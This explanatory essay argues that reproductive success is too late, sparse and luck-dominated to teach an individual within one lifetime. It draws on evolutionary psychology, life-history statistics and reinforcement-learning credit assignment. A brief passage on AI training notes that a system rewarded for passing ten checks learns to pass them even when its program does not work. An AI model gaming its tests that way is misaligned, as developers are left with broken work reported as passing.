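# Why reproductive outcomes cannot serve as a learning signal within one lifetime

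## What would it mean to learn from one's own reproductive success?

Natural selection makes heritable traits more common when their bearers leave more descendants. An organism's fitness is the expected contribution of its genes to later generations. Learning happens within one lifetime, as an individual changes its behaviour in response to its own experience. An animal could in principle learn from its reproductive success by noticing which of its actions lead to more descendants and repeating them. According to a well-known argument in evolutionary psychology, no animal could do this because the results arrive too late, too seldom and too affected by luck. The argument is relevant to why animals want food, warmth and sex, and people have more recently compared it with the training of AI systems, which learn from numerical scores.

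Suppose a forager in a small band comes back to camp with more food than she needs that day and has to decide how much to give her brother. Her own children go without whatever she gives away. She has no innate inclination towards any particular amount, so she has to learn the right one from its effect on her descendants.

She would start with a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as giving a third of the food when he has caught nothing. She would have to vary it, giving more in some seasons and less in others. Then she would need a reproductive outcome, an event or count that measures fitness in one life, such as the number of her children who reach adulthood. That count would be her reward, the number or internal signal that a learning process treats as success. She would then have to work out how much of the count came from the gifts and how much from the rains,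 the fevers, her choice of husband and several thousand other decisions, a task learning theorists call credit assignment. Finally, she would have to correct her policy while she still had years left to use it, although the horizon, the time between an action and the result used to score it, is longer than a childhood.

### Hamilton's rule

Her own children are also the wrong thing to count. Her brother carries many of the same genes, so a gift that lets him raise an extra child adds to the later copies of hers. Inclusive fitness takes this into account by adding, to an individual's own reproduction, the effects she has on the reproduction of her relatives, weighted by how closely she is related to them. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out the consequence in 1964. An inherited disposition to help a relative can spread when

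*C* < *r* × *B*

where *C* is the cost to the helper and *B* the benefit to the relative, both in expected offspring, and *r* is their relatedness, roughly the chance that the relative carries the same gene variant by common descent. For full siblings *r* is ½, and for first cousins it is ⅛. If a season of gifts costs the forager a tenth of a child, giving pays only when it brings her brother more than a fifth of a child.

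A woman who gives food to her brother cannot observe the loss of a tenth of a child, because the figure is an average: if ten women each gave away that much food, they would have one child fewer between them, on average. She cannot observe the benefit either, because it is the difference between the number of children her brother has and the number he would have had without her help. She can count her nieces and nephews, but she cannot tell how many of them she is responsible for.

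### The argument of Cosmides and Tooby

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby, who were among the founders of evolutionary psychology, used this kind of difficulty in an argument about the design of the mind. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology*, this research programme regards the mind as a collection of mechanisms adapted to the recurrent problems of our hunter-gatherer ancestors. The two were arguing against psychologists who explained most human behaviour by a few learning processes, such as association and trial and error, that work the same way on any subject matter. Cosmides and Tooby called such processes domain-general.

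Cosmides and Tooby (1987), in *From Evolution to Behavior*, asked what a purely general learner would need to behave adaptively. It would need an observable measure of fitness, and for simplicity they used the number of grandoffspring a person has by the end of life. The learner would then choose whichever action will lead to more grandoffspring. They applied this rule to a deliberately crude choice between eating fruit and eating faeces.

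A person cannot live two lives that differ only in diet and compare them. Someone who eats fruit and ends up with six grandchildren does not know whether eating faeces would have given her eight, since for all she can tell faeces are a rich food. Cosmides and Tooby (1995) called each life "a single, uncontrolled experiment" in *From Evolution to Adaptations to Behavior*, a later revision of the chapter.

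A woman could try to learn from other people, but imitating them helps only if they have already solved the problem. She could instead compare people who eat one food with people who eat another, but their lives would differ in many other ways, and she would have to wait two generations for the result. This method also requires a steady supply of people willing to experiment on themselves, and they would leave fewer descendants than those who only watched.

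She could judge food by its smell, and that would work, but she would then be relying on an inborn preference instead of using grandoffspring as her signal. Nothing smells bad in itself, and dung flies find the smell of faeces attractive. Disgust is a proximal signal that comes within seconds and that went along with fitness in the past.

In 1994 the two authors arranged their case under three reasons. Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Origins of domain specificity*, held that a purely general learner could not have produced fit behaviour because:

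1. What counts as an error differs from one area of life to another. Sex with a brother is an error, and so is refusing him food when he badly needs it and it costs little. A learner that had somehow discovered the benefit of avoiding kin as sexual partners would do harm by avoiding them in everything.
2. The relationships between behaviour and fitness are statistical and emerge over many generations, so an individual cannot observe them in one lifetime.
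3. The options multiply too fast for a learner with no built-in guidance to evaluate them. Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, had illustrated this with a person who picks one of 100 behaviours each minute: after six minutes there are a trillion possible sequences.

The second reason matters most for a question about learning signals. If a woman could see at once how each act changed her number of descendants, she could use that number to judge her choices about sex, food and illness, and it would not matter that errors look different in each. Cosmides and Tooby came close to saying this in 1995, when they wrote that fitness is the only general criterion of success and that nobody can observe it at the time of the decision. The multiplication of options is a problem for any learner with many choices, even one with instant and accurate feedback, so it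 has no special connection with reproduction.

Inbreeding harms children in a way that a parent could not detect from her own experience. The children of close relatives are more likely to inherit the same harmful gene variant from both parents, and more of them die young. But many of them live, and many children of unrelated parents die. Cosmides and Tooby imagined a woman who has sex with a relative and then loses the baby after a few months. She would have no more reason to blame the man's kinship than his eye colour, the time of day, or having waited too long to eat afterwards. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30 in 100 babies of unrelated parents die and 45 in 100 babies of close kin. A researcher would need about 160 births of each kind for a good chance of detecting that difference, which is far more than any one woman has.

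She would also have no reason to sort men into kin and non-kin. The sorting would not affect her fitness until she acted on it, so she could not learn the category just by counting grandchildren. Yet many people avoid sex with close relatives. One explanation, named after the anthropologist Edvard Westermarck, is that children who grow up in the same household come to feel little sexual interest in one another. Tooby and Cosmides used this as an example of a link between a cue, a rule and a fitness outcome that selection can "observe" but the individual cannot. Selection "observes" the link only in the sense that people who had the aversion left more surviving descendants, whether or not anyone knew why.

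### Why the family cannot teach the right amount

Helping kin adds a further obstacle, because nothing the forager sees when she looks at her brother indicates how much she should help him, and nothing that happens later shows whether she gave too much or too little. Asking someone older does not fully solve this because, as Cosmides and Tooby pointed out, the people around her do not share her interests exactly. Her brother's genes gain whenever the benefit to him exceeds half the cost to her. Their mother is equally related to both children, so her own genes gain whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. Selection should therefore have favoured mothers and brothers who urge more generosity than is good for the giver.

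| Whose inclusive fitness | She should help when | Smallest worthwhile benefit to the brother, if helping costs her 0.1 of a child |
|---|---|---|
| The forager's own | *C* < ½*B* | 0.2 |
| Their mother's | *C* < *B* | 0.1 |
| Her brother's | ½*C* < *B* | 0.05 |

The three disagree only in some cases. If the food would bring her brother half a child, all three are better off when she gives it, and if it would bring him a hundredth of a child, all three are better off when she keeps it. Her family's advice is sound in these easy cases, but it is biased when the food would bring him between 0.05 and 0.2 of a child, which is where she needs advice. Tooby and Cosmides concluded more generally that selection would work strongly against a child who absorbed whatever others taught, without any tendency to resist instruction that harmed her.

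People can still evolve an inclination to give the right amount without anybody learning it. Suppose that thousands of women differ slightly, for genetic reasons, in how strongly they feel moved to feed a brother. Some give too much and raise fewer children of their own, while others give too little and have fewer nieces and nephews who carry their genes. Over many generations, the inclinations closest to Hamilton's rule become common. Droughts, fevers and lucky hunts obscure the effect of these inclinations in any one life, but largely average out across a large population over many generations. Cosmides and Tooby wrote that natural selection "counts up" the results of alternative designs over millions of individuals and thousands of generations, and retains those that did best.

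Two processes are therefore at work, one inside the other. The slow outer loop changes which kinds of learner exist, according to their final results. The fast inner loop is the learning each individual does within its own life, according to whatever rewards it has. The forager is a lifetime learner, an individual that changes its behaviour from its own experience, so she belongs entirely to the inner loop.

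### Dawkins's list of rewards

Richard Dawkins had described how the two loops might fit together in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). Genes act too slowly to steer an animal from moment to moment, so they affect behaviour by building a nervous system in advance, much as a programmer writes a chess program and then has to leave it to play. Where the world is hard to predict, Dawkins suggested, the program could include a capacity to learn and two lists. One would contain things to count as rewarding, such as a sweet taste, orgasm, a mild temperature or a smiling child, and the other would contain unpleasant things, such as pain, nausea, an empty stomach and a screaming child. The animal then needs only to repeat actions that lead to the pleasant things and stop those that lead to the unpleasant ones.

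Learning from a built-in list of rewards greatly reduces the number of detailed instructions an animal needs, and it lets the animal cope with circumstances that never arose before. But every item on the list is a kind of forecast. Sweetness is on the list because sweet things were usually nourishing, and Dawkins noted that this forecast fails for saccharine, and for sugar where there is too much of it.

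The items on his list are proximal rewards, rewards that come soon after behaviour that tended to raise fitness in the past. For the forager, the list would need an entry such as pleasure at seeing her brother fed, stronger than her pleasure at feeding a cousin. With that reward in place, she can learn in a few weeks which foods he likes and when he is likely to come back with nothing. She can also learn what learning theorists call a value function, an estimate of how much reward will follow from a given situation, so that the sight of a particular fruit tree comes to please her before she has eaten anything. But she cannot learn how much her brother's hunger ought to matter to her. Cosmides and Tooby describe organisms as "adaptation executors, and not fitness pursuers".

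Dawkins differs from Cosmides and Tooby over how much has to be inborn. A single general-purpose learning process could work from Dawkins's list. Cosmides and Tooby concluded that the mind must contain many specialised procedures, each with its own rules for one kind of problem. Critics dispute that conclusion, but they may still accept the premise about what can be learned from one life.

### Three claims to keep apart

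Several claims are easily confused here, and they need different kinds of evidence. The narrowest is that an individual cannot learn from its reproductive outcomes. Whether that is true depends on how long the results take, how many there are and how much they are affected by luck, so the answer may vary between species. In 1994, Cosmides and Tooby wrote that the relevant relationships are "not observable during a single lifetime", and two pages later that they are "often not observable". The weaker wording is safer, since a bird that loses its eggs from an exposed nest has seen a reproductive result within weeks of choosing the site.

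Even if animals cannot learn from their reproductive outcomes, it does not directly follow that evolution must supply proximal rewards, because it can also build in a policy that works without reward. One of Cosmides and Tooby's own examples is the newly hatched herring gull, which pecks at the red spot on its parent's bill and so prompts the parent to regurgitate food. The chick does not need to find red spots pleasant for this to work. Guidance has to come from something other than the reproductive outcome, but how much of it takes the form of rewards, fixed responses or habits picked up from other animals is a further question.

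The last claim is that training an AI system is different because its developers can reward the result they intend. In 1992 Tooby and Cosmides gave the programmer the role of natural selection, which is to build in whatever a system cannot learn from the world. But a developer can also start many copies of a system on the same task, let each make a complete attempt, called an episode, and score them all by how they finished, which selection could never do for the forager. A reward given only for the final result is an outcome reward. Training this way avoids the forager's problem of having only one life, but the reward is still sparse, meaning absent at almost every step, so credit assignment remains a problem. The score's usefulness also depends on how well the test measures what the developer wants. If the developer wants a working program and rewards one that passes ten checks, the system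 learns from passing those checks, even if the program doesn't work.

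## How late, rare and noisy is reproductive feedback in a human life?

Davison and Gurven (2021), in *Human uniqueness?*, pooled birth and death records from five groups of living or recent hunter-gatherers: the Ache of Paraguay, the Agta of the Philippines, the Hadza of Tanzania, the Hiwi of Venezuela and the Ju/'hoansi of Botswana and Namibia. *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis With Help From Older Dependent Children*, a simulation study that uses the same records, puts a woman's first birth at about 20 and her last at about 38, with 3.1 years between births on average. A woman who lives through all her childbearing years has about six children. Among the Baka, a forager people of central Africa, the median age at first birth is about 18 and the median gap between births is just under three years, according to *Growth pattern from birth to adulthood in African pygmies of known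 age*.

These are the ages at which the forager would see each result if she lived that long. The table counts a person as grown at 20.

| Her age | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 | She has her first child |
| 23 to 35 | About half of her births fall in these years |
| 38 | She has her last child, and her eldest is 18 |
| 40 | Her first grandchild arrives, if her eldest is a daughter who has lived |
| 58 | Her youngest child is grown, so her number of grown children is final |
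| 76 | Her youngest child, if a daughter, has her own last child |
| 96 | That grandchild is grown |

She makes almost every decision about her own childbearing before any of her children has grown up. Her number of grandchildren, the measure Cosmides and Tooby used, would not be final until she was 76.

A typical grandchild is born well after the earliest one. *X-Linked MTMR8 Diversity and Evolutionary History of Sub-Saharan Populations* gives the generation time in present-day hunter-gatherers, the average age of a parent when a child is born, as about 26 years for women and 32 for men. A woman would then be about 52 at the birth of a typical grandchild through a daughter and 58 through a son, and in her seventies when that grandchild was grown. Geneticists have also tried to infer ancient generation times from the mix of mutations people carry, because older parents pass on a different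 mix. But *Limited role of generation time changes in driving the evolution* found that changes in generation time explain only a limited part of the shift in this mix, so the hunter-gatherer figures are the safer guide.

Many women die before any of this happens. Davison and Gurven found that only a third of newborn girls in the hunter-gatherer groups live to the oldest age at which women there give birth, about 50 in the pooled data. Women who reach that age have a fair chance of growing old, since *Reading hominin life history in fossil bones and teeth* gives the modal lifespan in hunter-gatherer populations as 68 to 79 years. Even so, fewer than one newborn girl in three will see a grandchild grow up.

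The share of children who reach adulthood is less certain. *The effect on the equilibrium sickle cell allele frequency*, a simulation study, states as background that more than half of hunter-gatherer children died before reproductive age. A rough check suggests slightly better survival. Van Daalen and Caswell (2017) calculated in *Lifetime reproductive output* that a newborn Hadza girl will have 3.13 births on average, counting the girls who die young and have none. A woman who lives through her childbearing years has about six, so about half of all girls must be alive at the usual ages for having children, and somewhat more than half must reach adulthood. A forager with six children can therefore expect about three to grow up.

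Some reproductive feedback comes early. Infants die at a high rate in these groups, so a mother learns of many of her losses within a year or two of a birth, and a child who reaches five has passed much of the danger. Delay alone would not prevent her from learning, but she has only about six children to learn from, and their survival depends on much besides what she did.

### How much of the result is luck

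van Daalen and Caswell asked how different the lives of identical women would be. Their model gives every girl the same chance of dying at each age and the same chance of having a baby at each age. Each year she lives or dies, and if she lives she has a baby or does not, and the model adds up her births when she dies. Some earlier calculations had given every woman of 26 a quarter of a baby when the birth rate at that age was 0.25. van Daalen and Caswell gave one woman in four a whole baby, which is more realistic and produces more variation.

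Among identical Hadza women, the standard deviation of lifetime births is 3.36, larger than the mean of 3.13. Differences in lifespan account for 79% of the variance, and luck in having babies while they are alive accounts for the rest. The figures for the Ache are similar. In Sweden in 2010, nearly every girl lived through her childbearing years, so lifespan accounted for only 1.4% of the variance, but identical women would still have averaged 1.97 births with a standard deviation of 1.34.

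These numbers are what chance would produce by itself. They do not prove that real women are identical, and van Daalen and Caswell warn against reading them that way. To find out how much real differences matter, ecologists divide the variance in two. They take some trait *x* that an individual keeps for life, such as its general vigour, and write lifetime reproductive success as *R*:

Var(*R*) = E[Var(*R* | *x*)] + Var(E[*R* | *x*])

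Suppose they sort birds into groups of equal vigour. The last term measures how much the group averages differ, and they attribute it to traits. The term before it measures how much birds within a group differ, and they call it luck.

In *Pluck or luck*, Snyder and Ellner applied this to the black-legged kittiwake, a long-lived seabird, and to two plants of the American sagebrush steppe. A seedling's starting position explained very little of the variation in lifetime reproduction, though they had expected it to matter a great deal because a seedling too close to a large neighbour usually dies. In *Variance as a life history outcome*, van Daalen and Caswell (2020) collected results for other species.

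| Species | Outcome | Share of variance due to traits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-legged kittiwake | Lifetime offspring | 38.9% |
| Black-legged kittiwake | Length of life | 33.7% |
| Southern fulmar | Lifetime offspring | 22% |
| Southern fulmar | Length of life | 5.9% |
| Laboratory insects | Length of life | 35% (median) |
| Sagebrush and wheatgrass | Lifetime offspring | Under 2% |
| Humans, several populations | Length of life | Under 10% |

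The kittiwake figure probably overstates the role of traits, because Snyder and Ellner assumed that the birds that survive best are also exactly the ones that breed most often. The human figure is for length of life, not reproduction, so it is only indirect evidence about the forager.

Later studies separated different kinds of luck and still found that luck outweighs traits. Snyder, Ellner and Hooker (2021), in *Time and Chance*, split luck by age and found that early luck matters most, because it largely determines whether an individual breeds at all. Snyder and Ellner (2022), in *Snared in an Evil Time*, added luck in the environment, such as a gap opening in the forest above a young tree, and studied two tropical trees, a desert shrub, a fire-adapted herb and the fulmar. Depending on the species, the main influence was luck in survival, growth or the environment, and traits mattered less.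 Hernández, Ellner and colleagues (2024), in *The natural history of luck*, compared population models for 80 animal and 160 plant species and found that when a few individuals have most of the offspring, the cause is overwhelmingly luck in survival. Snyder and Ellner (2024), in *To Prosper, Live Long*, likewise found that individuals with exceptionally many offspring are generally those that happened to live exceptionally long.

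These studies show that reproductive outcomes are a poor guide to their causes. In one of Snyder and Ellner's models, individuals differ in how many offspring they can expect each year, and chance decides how long each adult lives. An individual with more offspring than 90% of the population most likely had a yearly expectation less than half a standard deviation above average, and there was a substantial probability that it was below average. A woman who concluded from her large family that she had been doing something right would often be mistaken. The studies do not directly measure how much an animal's choices matter, because a lifelong habit would count as a trait, but a habit changed halfway through life would count as luck, along with storms and predators.

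### When healthy mothers make different choices

If the forager could live long enough and have enough children, luck would even out, but confounding would remain. Confounding occurs when a third factor affects both a choice and its apparent result.

In an invented example, 100 mothers are healthy and 100 are sickly, and each has one child. Healthy mothers bring home more food, so 80 of them share it with relatives, while only 20 of the sickly mothers do. Sharing slightly lowers a child's chance of survival, from 70% to 65% if the mother is healthy and from 40% to 35% if she is sickly.

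| | Mothers who share | Mothers who keep |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 80 mothers, 52 children live | 20 mothers, 14 children live |
| Sickly | 20 mothers, 7 children live | 80 mothers, 32 children live |
| All | 100 mothers, 59 children live | 100 mothers, 46 children live |

Sharing lowers every child's chance of survival by five percentage points, but the survival rate is 13 points higher among children whose mothers share. Someone who watched all 200 families would conclude that sharing is good for one's children, and watching 20,000 would only make her more certain. She could avoid the mistake by comparing mothers who are equally healthy, but she would first have to know that health matters and be able to see it.

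A reproductive outcome can also change the behaviour that seems to have caused it. Among wild chimpanzees, according to figures that Davison and Gurven cite, a mother whose infant dies before age four has her next one after 2.2 years on average, compared with 5.7 years if the infant lives. Mothers breed again sooner after losing an infant, which explains at least part of the link between short birth intervals and infant deaths, but an observer might think that rapid breeding kills infants.

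The usual remedy is to experiment. The forager could use an arbitrary rule, such as the phase of the moon, to decide whether to share or keep her food, so that her health no longer affected the choice. Luck would then be the only remaining problem, and we can calculate how many lives she would need to overcome it.

### How many lives it would take

Suppose that one group of women follows one policy and an equal group follows another, and that women in the better group have more children by an average of *D*. If the number of children has variance *V* among women who follow the same policy, the number of women needed in each group is about

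*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V* ÷ *D*²

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5% when the policies are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Because *D* is squared, detecting an advantage a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many lives.

About two surviving children per woman is a reasonable long-run average because it keeps a population steady. All the small-scale societies that Davison and Gurven studied were growing, but no population can grow for thousands of generations. With a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, a policy that gives women 10% more surviving children raises the average to 2.2, and *n* is 2 × 7.85 × 4 ÷ 0.04, or about 1,570. The other rows in the table use van Daalen and Caswell's calculated figures for births. The Hutterites are a North American religious community with very large families.

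| What is counted | Mean | Variance | Lives per group for a 10% advantage | Lives per group for a 1% advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving children, round figures | 2 | 4 | 1,570 | 157,000 |
| Hadza births | 3.13 | 11.30 | 1,810 | 181,000 |
| Ache births | 4.48 | 17.23 | 1,350 | 135,000 |
| Hutterite births | 7.53 | 8.58 | 240 | 24,000 |

The Hadza and Ache rows overstate the difficulty by including girls who died in childhood, since a woman who is trying out policies has already survived that. The Hutterites, who had a life expectancy of about 70, lost few girls before adulthood, which is partly why their number is so much lower. But the rows also understate the difficulty by counting births rather than surviving children, because each child's survival adds more luck. As a rough correction for both, if between 55 and 60 in every 100 girls reach adulthood, and each woman's children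 survive independently at the same rate, then grown Hadza women have about 3.1 surviving children with a variance between 3.2 and 4.1. Detecting a 10% advantage would then take between 500 and 700 women in each group, and detecting a 1% advantage between 50,000 and 70,000.

A forager woman has one life, and her whole band might have a few dozen people. She could treat each child as a separate trial, raising three one way and three another. The clearest result she could get is for all three children in one group to live and all three in the other to die. If luck alone determined which three of the six lived, there would be 20 equally likely sets of survivors, and two of them would give this result, so it would happen one time in ten. A scientist would not accept that as evidence, and the woman could not repeat the trial.

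### How much one number can carry

In information theory, one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The entropy of a number, in bits, is the average amount of information someone gains by learning it. This is also the most information the number can provide, on average, about anything else.

A Poisson distribution describes a count produced by many small, independent chances. If the number of a woman's surviving children follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2, about 14 women in 100 have none, 27 have one, 27 have two, 18 have three, and the rest have more. The entropy of this count is about 2.5 bits. A more variable count has higher entropy, but even with the full variance of Hadza births, the entropy is at most 3.8 bits.

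Those 2.5 bits are all the information a person's final number of children gives about a lifetime of choices. In Tooby and Cosmides's illustration, a person chooses one of 100 behaviours each minute, and specifying a single choice takes 6.6 bits. Even if luck played no part, her final number of children could not identify the best behaviour for one minute of her life.

Most of the 2.5 bits reflect luck, such as fevers and droughts, rather than her choices. Suppose that half of all women share food and half keep it, and that women average 2.2 surviving children under one policy and 2 under the other. Learning how many surviving children a woman has then provides only about 0.003 bits about which policy she followed. A learner would also have to work out how to divide that information among thousands of earlier choices.

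The final count leaves out some of what she knows. She remembers when each child was born, which ones died, and what they had eaten the day before they died, which is far more than 2.5 bits of information. But most of the extra detail has no bearing on whether her policies were good, and to pick out the part that does, she would already need some idea of what kills children.

### What selection can detect

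Selection acts on the same lucky and unlucky lives, but it combines the results of many. Snyder and Ellner worked out how a population's average trait changes from one generation to the next when luck dominates individual success. The expected change depends on how much the trait improves average reproduction, and hardly at all on population size. The variance around that change is inversely proportional to population size, because good and bad luck average out among people with the same trait.

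Their formula can be applied to a gene variant that half of a population of 10,000 carries and that gives its bearers 1% more children, though this simplifies the human case because they derived the formula for organisms that pass their traits on exactly. Selection raises the variant's share by about a quarter of a percentage point per generation. If luck affects births as much as it does among the Hadza, it also moves the share up or down at random by about half a point, so it is likely to hide the advantage in any one generation. Over many generations, the gains from selection add up while the random changes partly cancel. After 100 generations, or about 2,900 years and a million lives, selection would have carried the variant from 50% to about 73%, and the accumulated effect of luck would be about five points.

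Pooling also removes much of the confounding. Sexual reproduction reshuffles genes every generation, so a variant that makes women more generous ends up in both healthy and sickly women. This works much like the forager's arbitrary rule, but without anyone having to devise it.

Selection still cannot reliably pick out very small advantages, because gene frequencies also change at random, a process called drift. The effective size *N* of a population is the size of an idealised population that would drift equally fast. Drift outweighs advantages well below about 1/(2*N*). By the standard formula of the geneticist Motoo Kimura, a new variant with a tenth of that advantage is only about 10% more likely to spread to the whole population than one with no effect, while a variant with ten times that advantage is about 20 times as likely to.

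For an effective size of 10,000, a round figure often used for ancestral humans, the threshold is 0.005%, or one extra surviving child among 10,000 women who have two each. A researcher would need to compare two groups of more than six billion women each to detect a difference that small with the reliability assumed above. Selection can act on such small differences partly because it does not have to work reliably in every case. Most new variants with a small advantage disappear by chance, and adaptation comes from the few that last.

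The effective population size can be much smaller than the number of individuals alive. Snyder and Ellner point out that when few of the young survive to breed, only the survivors help average out luck, and that luck averages out even less when a few adults have most of the offspring. Snyder and colleagues cite a population of Florida scrub jays in which the five most successful females together raised more young than the 250 least successful. Genetic drift was the main cause of changes in the jays' gene frequencies, according to an analysis of their genomes.

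## Why can't a learner trace such a result back to the choices behind it?

Even if fevers and droughts never struck and the forager's number of surviving children depended only on what she did, she would still face the problem of credit assignment, which is working out how much each of her thousands of choices contributed to that one number. Reinforcement learning, the branch of computing concerned with systems that learn from rewards, has two main ways of relating a result to earlier actions. Policy-gradient methods, in their simplest form, are applied after an attempt is over and use the final score to adjust how likely each action is in future. Temporal-difference learning adjusts an estimate of future reward after every step.

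### Adjusting every action by the final score

A policy-gradient learner has a policy with adjustable numbers, written together as *θ*, which set the probability of each action in each situation. The learner completes an episode of *H* actions, receives a final score *R*, and changes *θ* like this:

*θ* ← *θ* + *α* × *R* × [∇log *π*(*a*₁|*s*₁) + ∇log *π*(*a*₂|*s*₂) + … + ∇log *π*(*a*_H|*s*_H)]

Here *π*(*a*|*s*) is the probability of taking action *a* in situation *s*, and moving *θ* in the direction ∇log *π*(*a*|*s*) makes that action more likely. The learning rate *α* sets the size of the change. Every action in the episode becomes more likely after a positive score and less likely after a negative one. On average, these changes move the policy towards higher scores.

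Every action receives the same *R*. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that takes ten actions and reaches its goal. The update makes all ten more likely, although some may have been useless. The learner can only tell the useful actions from the useless ones over many episodes, because the useless ones turn up just as often in failures as in successes.

To see how the noise grows, suppose that each of *H* actions either adds one point to the final score or takes one away, and that the learner starts by choosing at random. For any one action, the score is its own point plus the total from the other *H* − 1 actions, which it does not affect. The update therefore pushes the action in the right direction by 1 on average, with noise that has a standard deviation of √(*H* − 1). The last column of the table gives the number of episodes, 4 × (*H* − 1), that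 the learner must average to get the direction right for a given action about 98% of the time.

| Actions per episode | Average push in the right direction | Noise (standard deviation) | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 36 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 32 | 4,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 100 | 40,000 |

A forager who made 10,000 such choices would need about 40,000 lives, even in a world without luck. Dividing the score by *H* to keep it within fixed limits would not help, because it would shrink each action's contribution and the noise by the same factor. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) proves more generally that, for a single final score between 0 and 1, the variance of the update grows at most in proportion to *H*. When rewards accumulate along the way, the standard limit grows with the cube of *H*. Both are upper limits, so the actual variance can be lower. In the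 paper's control tasks, the average update also became stronger as episodes got longer, which offsets some of the noise.

Programmers usually subtract a typical score from *R*, so an episode counts as good only if it went better than usual. A woman with four surviving children, where two is normal, would then strengthen her choices by two instead of four. This removes some noise without changing the average direction of learning, but it still gives all her choices the same credit.

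The table also assumes that each action's contribution doesn't depend on the other actions. A choice is much harder to judge if it leads to a reward only when later choices are also right. Suppose a learner makes a good first move but is rewarded only if it then guesses ten yes-or-no choices correctly. The reward will follow the good move about once in 1,000 attempts, or about once in a million if there are twenty later choices. *The Variance of Thought* (2026) distinguishes between trying a good action and finding out how good it is. A learner with a varied enough policy will soon try the action by chance, but if the only reward comes at the end, the number of attempts needed to measure the action's advantage can grow exponentially with the number of remaining steps.

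A learner can avoid some of this noise by varying its whole policy once per episode instead of varying each action. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) finds that varying each action adds a source of noise that grows roughly in proportion to the number of actions, while varying the whole policy does not. Long tasks may still be harder for a learner that varies its whole policy, because success becomes rarer. Natural selection resembles this approach, since a woman carries the same genes through all her decisions. The forager could imitate it by following one rule for her whole life, but that would give her only one trial.

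### Passing credit back one step at a time

Temporal-difference learning does not wait for the end. The learner keeps a value function, with an estimate *V*(*s*) for each situation *s*. Each time it moves from *s* to a new situation *s*′ and receives a reward *r* on the way, it corrects the estimate for the situation it has just left:

*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + *α*[*r* + *γV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)]

The discount factor *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The bracket contains the prediction error, the difference between what the learner expects now and what it expected a moment ago. If the learner reaches a better state than it expected, that improvement serves as a signal immediately, even though no reward has arrived.

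*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes the method to the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who published it in 1988. Each update depends on only one reward and one change of situation, so it contains little noise. But the learner corrects one guess using another, and early in learning both may be wrong. Sutton tested the method on a random walk over five states and found that it learned faster, and from less data, than a learner that waited for the final result.

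The method is weak when the only reward comes at the end. Suppose a path runs through ten situations, with a reward of 1 on leaving the tenth and nothing before that. Every estimate starts at 0, the learning rate is ½, and there is no discounting (*γ* = 1). On the first walk, the learner moves from situation 1 to situation 2, receives nothing, and finds that the estimate for situation 2 is also 0, so it has nothing to correct. The same happens at every step until the last, when the estimate for situation 10 rises to 0.5. On the second walk, the estimate for situation 9 rises for the first time, because situation 10 now has a value.

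| Walks completed | Estimate for situation 1 | Situation 6 | Situation 9 | Situation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 19 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Situation 1 first receives credit on the tenth walk, and then only for a thousandth of the reward. Its estimate takes 19 walks to get halfway to the correct value. A learning rate of 1 would give situation 1 credit for the whole reward on the tenth walk, but no sooner.

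The forager has only one life to learn from. If her adult life consisted of these ten stages, with her number of grown children as the reward at the end, temporal-difference learning would change only her estimate for the last stage after one life. The choices she made at 20 would receive no credit until her tenth life. *RUDDER* (2018) makes the same point about delayed rewards in general. Temporal-difference estimates take a long time to correct because the reward initially changes only the estimate for the step just before it. Estimates from complete episodes are noisier.

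A learner could replay her life in memory ten times, and this would assign some credit to her earliest choices. But each replay would contain the same luck and the same mixture of choices, so she would still be learning from one life.

### Eligibility traces

A learner can carry credit back faster by marking each situation it passes through and letting the mark fade. The lecture slides *Eligibility Traces* describe the mark as "a short-term, fading memory". The learner applies each prediction error to every marked situation, in proportion to the mark's remaining strength. With no discounting, each mark keeps a fraction *λ* of its strength at each step, where *λ* is between 0 and 1.

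In the ten-situation path, a *λ* of 0.9 leaves situation 1 with 0.9⁹, or about 39%, of its mark when the reward arrives, so situation 1's estimate rises to 0.19 on the first walk. With a *λ* of 0.5, only 0.2% of the mark is left. With a *λ* of 1, every situation receives full credit, as it would if the learner waited for the final result.

Full credit is harmless on this path because the reward always comes. When the final result depends partly on luck, a long trace also credits or blames every earlier situation for that luck. An intermediate *λ* usually works best, as the slides show for a random walk over 19 states. A trace that kept half its strength after 20 years would have to fade by only about one part in 10,000 each day. It would give almost the same credit to everything the forager did in a given month, so she would again have a single score for thousands of choices.

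### What discounting does to a result twenty years away

The discount factor *γ* limits how far ahead a learner looks. A reward *n* steps away has a weight of *γ*ⁿ, so if *γ* is 0.99 per day, a reward loses half its weight in 69 days. A reward twenty years (about 7,300 days) away, such as one for a baby reaching adulthood, would have a weight of about 10⁻³², too small to have any practical effect on the learner's choices.

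She would need a factor of about 0.9999 per day to keep half the weight after 20 years, or about 0.99999993 per decision if she made one every minute.

A patient learner has a noisier signal to learn from, because she now gives each choice credit for everything good or bad that happens in the following decades. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) measured the effect of a longer horizon on a system learning to recognise images of handwritten digits, a task where looking ahead was useless. Raising the discount factor lengthened the horizon, so that each guess also received credit for later ones. The number of attempts needed for 99% accuracy rose almost linearly with the horizon, though the fit was poorer for short horizons and for larger models. The forager would have to lengthen her horizon from about 100 days to about 10,000 to take account of her children's survival.

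### How long a gap can an animal bridge?

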